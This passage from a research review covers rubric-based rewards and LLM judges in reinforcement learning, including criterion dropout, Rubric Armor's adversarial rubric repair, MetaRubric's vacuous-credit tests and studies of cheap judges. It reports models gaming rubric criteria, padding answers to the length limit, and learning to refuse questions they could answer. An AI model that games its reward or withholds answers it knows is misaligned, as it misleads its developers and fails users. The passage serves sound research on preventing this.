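The science score fell 21.5 points from its peak without dropout, and still fell 16.4 points with half the criteria dropped. Stopping near the peak, around step 200, would have helped far more than dropout, but a developer has to know when the score has peaked. Dropout is most useful for limiting the damage if training runs too long.

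Results on the smaller models were less consistent. Dropping half the criteria gained 3.0 points in medicine at 4 billion parameters and nothing at 1.7 billion. Each setting had one run, so part of this is chance. In a sweep on the 8-billion-parameter medical model, dropout rates from 20% to 50% did at least as well as no dropout, and 60% did slightly worse. A rival method that puts more weight on the criteria whose verdicts vary most between rollouts scored 27.0, which was worse than making no change. The criteria that vary most may be the ones the model is learning to game.

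Dropout also works less well when criteria duplicate each other. If two criteria test for the same thing and each is dropped independently half the time, both are dropped only a quarter of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore grouped criteria with similar wording and dropped each group together, which raised Claude's scores further in both domains and at all three sizes.

Dropout suits a long checklist for scoring a grader's rationale, but it seems riskier for the three main components of a composite reward. If dropout removed the grade component from a third of the steps, the model would spend those steps learning whatever raised the depth score.

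### Using fixed rules where possible

Another approach gives the judge less to decide. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, train models to answer questions about images and sort the criteria by whether a program could check them. In their training data for the scoring model, about 61% could be checked this way. The method, RLR³, scores such a criterion in two stages:

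1. A language model reads the answer and extracts the relevant value, such as a time or a position. It doesn't see the correct value, so it can't copy it.
2. A fixed rule compares the extracted value with the correct one.

A language model still judges the remaining criteria, using a reference text but not the image. If it could see the image, it might work out the answer itself and credit a response that never gave one.

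To test this, they wrote 1,000 bad responses, including some designed to fool the scoring model. The table shows accuracy on ordinary responses, followed by how often three kinds of bad response wrongly received credit.

| Set-up | Ordinary accuracy | No final answer | Wrong but plausible | Designed to fool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 95.0% | 11.5% | 5.6% | 18.0% |
| Image visible | 94.9% | 14.1% | 6.6% | 18.7% |
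| Correct values visible | 94.6% | 15.7% | 7.5% | 22.4% |
| No fixed rule | 95.3% | 15.1% | 7.1% | 21.2% |

Accuracy on ordinary responses is nearly the same in every row and is highest, by a small margin, without the fixed rule, so a developer who tested only on those responses would have no reason to prefer the full method. The differences on bad responses are a few percentage points, which can still matter when training reinforces whatever gets through. Even with every protection, 18% of the undeserved credit in the hardest group got through.

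Models trained with RLR³ averaged 0.8 to 1.7 points higher across 15 benchmarks than models rewarded only for correct final answers. The whole reward differed between the two, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of fixed rules.

The same approach could check part of a grader's explanation. For the student's equation, the extractor would read the rationale and report any lost solution named there, without being given the correct answer, 0. B mentions no lost solution and would fail. The rationale that names step 2 but gets the division wrong would also fail, although the location component can't catch it. Many errors in proofs, such as a missing existence argument, can't be reduced to one value and have to be judged.

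### Repairing the criteria

A developer can also look for loopholes before the model finds them. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, do this with several language models that take turns:

1. An attacker writes a bad answer that should satisfy the whole rubric.
2. The judge scores it. If it gets full marks, a separate model checks that the fault is real and serious.
3. A repairer rewrites the rubric so that the answer no longer gets full marks.
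4. A reviewer checks that the repair catches the fault and leaves the other valid criteria intact.

The loop ends after seven rounds, or after several rounds without an accepted repair. In a simple example, the rubric requires the capital of France, and the attacker answers that it is Paris, a city in Asia. The repaired rubric also requires the correct location.

The team measured a rubric's accuracy by how often it gave the better of two answers the higher score. Over nine test sets, accuracy averaged 70.1% for rubrics that a model wrote directly, 74.0% for the best rival method and 77.1% for the repaired rubrics. It fell to 71.7% when the attacker only described possible faults instead of writing bad answers, and to 72.8% when it wrote answers that met the rubric but had no deliberate faults. The number of criteria hardly grew, so the rubrics did not improve just by getting longer.

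Training on the repaired rubrics gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons, but the evidence that it reduced reward hacking is indirect. On one 7-billion-parameter model, the best rival method had a slightly higher win rate in plain comparisons, but the repaired rubrics had the higher win rate once the evaluation corrected for length and formatting. Yang and colleagues did not track the gap between a training judge and a stronger one during training, so the models may have found loopholes that the attacker missed.

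In *MetaRubric*, Fan and Yoon (2026) instead repair the criteria during training, when the ways the model exploits them are visible. They address a failure they call vacuous credit, in which the judge marks a criterion as met although the required content is absent. To test for it, they took 1,000 responses that had received credit for some criterion and had GPT-5.5 remove everything that criterion required. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0% of cases, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%. When GPT-5.5 removed only irrelevant general statements, the figures were 93.1% and 95.0%. Deleting the required content therefore lowered GPT-4o-mini's rate of giving credit by only about 11 percentage points compared with deleting filler. Some of the responses may have lacked the required content before the deletion, but in those cases the credit would also be undeserved.

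This test is easy to adapt to graders. A developer can take rationales that got credit for explaining the error, delete the explanation and score them again. If most still get credit, the reward component isn't measuring explanation.

MetaRubric makes the judge give three scores for each criterion: whether the response satisfies it, whether the required content is present, and whether the evidence supports it. The criterion earns only the lowest of the three:

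$$\rho_k = \min\left(u_k^{\text{sat}},\, u_k^{\text{cov}},\, u_k^{\text{sup}}\right)$$

For most tasks, the reward also includes a check that doesn't depend on the judge's reading of the criteria. A small model that sees only the response answers multiple-choice questions about the facts the response should contain. After each stage of training, the method gives more weight to the kinds of criteria that the model being trained often fails, and rewrites unclear criteria. For example, "Considers the patient's location" might become "asks for the patient's location". The method accepts a new wording only if it brings the judge into closer agreement with a reference panel on held-out responses and keeps the original meaning.

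On PubMedQA, a test with definite answers, three models trained with MetaRubric scored 6.0 to 20.4 points higher than with ordinary GRPO and a fixed rubric. Much of that gain did not require changing the rubric, since variants of GRPO that kept it fixed came within 0.2 to 1.8 points of MetaRubric. On a difficult part of HealthBench, removing the evidence checks lowered a 4-billion-parameter model's score by 1.2 points, and freezing the rubric's weights and wording lowered it by 3.2. Each configuration had only one run.

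The same model, retrained from the start with the finished rubric, scored only 9.0 on that test, compared with 13.0 for the full method and 10.6 for ordinary GRPO with a fixed rubric. Criteria refined to catch the mistakes a model makes late in training may give it little to learn from early on. If this result holds more generally, developers can't repair a rubric once and reuse it for every new model.

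### Are cheap judges good enough?

All these remedies assume that a judge's errors do real damage. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues, 2026) presents the main evidence that the damage may be small. They screened 52 models as judges and used 12 of them to train models of up to 8 billion parameters on medical, legal and financial questions. Three frontier models then scored the trained models' answers. On a scale where 1 is a perfect answer, models trained with Gemma 4 26B, a small open model, as the judge scored on average within 0.01 of those trained with the best judge. Grading 1,000 tasks cost $0.45 with Gemma and $133.20 with Claude Opus 4.6, but nobody trained a model with Claude as the judge to see whether it would have done better.

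Agreement with the frontier models did not reliably identify the best judge. On the mixed medical test, GPT-OSS-20B had an F1 of 0.81 and the model it trained scored 0.37, while Grok 4.20 had an F1 of 0.71 and its model scored 0.46. Still, agreement was more predictive than the paper's title suggests. On the hard medical questions, the correlation between a judge's F1 and the score of the 8-billion-parameter model it trained is 0.82 without one run that collapsed, and 0.27 with it. The judge in that run was an untrained copy of the model being trained. It had a respectable F1 of 0.76, but the trained model ended at 0.08, half its score before training. Training with the least accurate judge lowered a 1.7-billion-parameter model's score from 0.08 to 0.03.

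The conflict with the panel experiment is smaller than it looks, for several reasons:

- Cheap does not mean weak. GPT-OSS-120B was the strong judge for Mahmoud and colleagues and is one of the inexpensive ones here, where Gemma 4 31B agreed with the frontier models more closely still.
- Even the weak judge did some good. HealthBench scores in the panel experiment started at about 0.23, so a final 0.277 was still an improvement, roughly half of what the strong judge achieved.
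- Plesner and colleagues stopped at step 99 on medical questions and step 49 on the others. With the weak judge, quality peaked at around step 200 in the panel experiment, where each step covered a similar number of questions.
- The frontier models scored the trained models against the same kind of rubric as in training, which can't reveal what the rubrics leave out.

The legal and financial runs also showed signs of trouble. Answers grew from about 2,000 tokens to nearly 5,000, the maximum allowed, and by the end between 35% and 96% were cut off. Plesner and colleagues say they did not test for reward hacking and that the added length could be useful detail or padding. Their results support using an inexpensive judge for a short run after comparing several candidates, but provide little evidence about long runs.

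### Random and systematic errors

Part of the disagreement could come from the kind of errors judges make. Suppose a judge wrongly credits a bad rationale with probability $a$ and wrongly rejects a good one with probability $b$, at random. The expected difference in reward between good and bad is then

$$(1-b) - a = 1 - a - b$$

If a judge randomly passes 20% of bad rationales and fails 20% of good ones, good rationales still earn 0.6 more reward on average than bad ones, compared with 1 more under a perfect judge. The random errors weaken the training signal but give the model no pattern to exploit. This fits earlier work cited by Plesner and colleagues, in which randomly flipping up to 20% of programming test results changed final performance by only about one point. If the judge's errors instead all favour one feature, such as technical language, a bad rationale with that feature earns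 full reward every time.

Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, tested which errors a model carries over to new questions. Their models of 7 and 8 billion parameters answered short factual questions or said "I don't know", which earned half a point. When a judge wrongly accepted particular answers, the model memorised them for those questions only. In one experiment, the reward accepted an arbitrary 35% of wrong answers. After training, the reward accepted 83–85% of the model's wrong answers to the training questions but only 35–36% of its wrong answers to new questions, no more than chance.

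Judge errors about a whole kind of question carried over to new questions of that kind. The 750 training questions included twelve about capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia, that a Llama model answered correctly. A strict judge rejected eleven of those answers. After training, the model refused to answer 98% of the new questions about former capitals it had known. To confirm the cause, Yue and Vance set the twelve verdicts by hand under a more lenient reward. The model refused 5% of the questions when all twelve answers were accepted and 90% when all were rejected. It hadn't forgotten the capitals, since it gave nearly all of them correctly when it could not say "I don't know". A majority vote of five judges didn't prevent the refusals, because the judges made the same mistake.

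Models also carry habits of form over to new questions. A reward that favoured long answers made answers to new questions longer in all eight runs. The loose matching that Mahmoud and colleagues found is probably closer to a habit of form than to a wrong verdict on one fact, because a model can mention the right topic in any answer. That would explain why the exploitation rate rose on test questions too.

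But random errors can still do harm. On one dataset, grading against the answer key rejected 37–39% of correct answers because their wording didn't match, and these rejections were spread across all kinds of question. The Llama model learned to refuse 70% of new questions, and four of six runs with another model ended with it refusing everything. Every error was a rejection of a correct answer, which made "I don't know" the better choice. A judge that randomly rejects good explanations of errors could likewise teach a grader to accept submissions without comment, if accepting them is penalised less often.

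The distinction between random and systematic errors explains why random flips do little harm while a consistent blind spot can remove a whole category. It doesn't settle the dispute over cheap judges, because Plesner and colleagues used real judges, whose errors are surely not all random, and did not study which errors mattered. Yue and Vance tested only short factual answers. No experiment here compares random and systematic errors at the same rate in open-ended training.

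Yue and Vance also tried training without a judge, rewarding the answer that most of the untrained model's samples agreed on. On average this did as well as using the answer key, but it fell 3.4 points short where the model was overconfident. Graders that accept most flawed proofs would probably have the same problem, because the majority verdict would be too lenient.

Their other advice is easier to apply to graders. Before training, a developer can run the judge on rationales known to be sound and count its rejections separately for each kind of error, such as sign slips, lost solutions and missing existence arguments. If the judge rejects most of the sound rationales about missing existence arguments, the grader may learn to stop reporting those errors. In their experiment, twelve of the 750 training questions were enough to lose the capitals, even though the overall accuracy and refusal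 rates looked normal.
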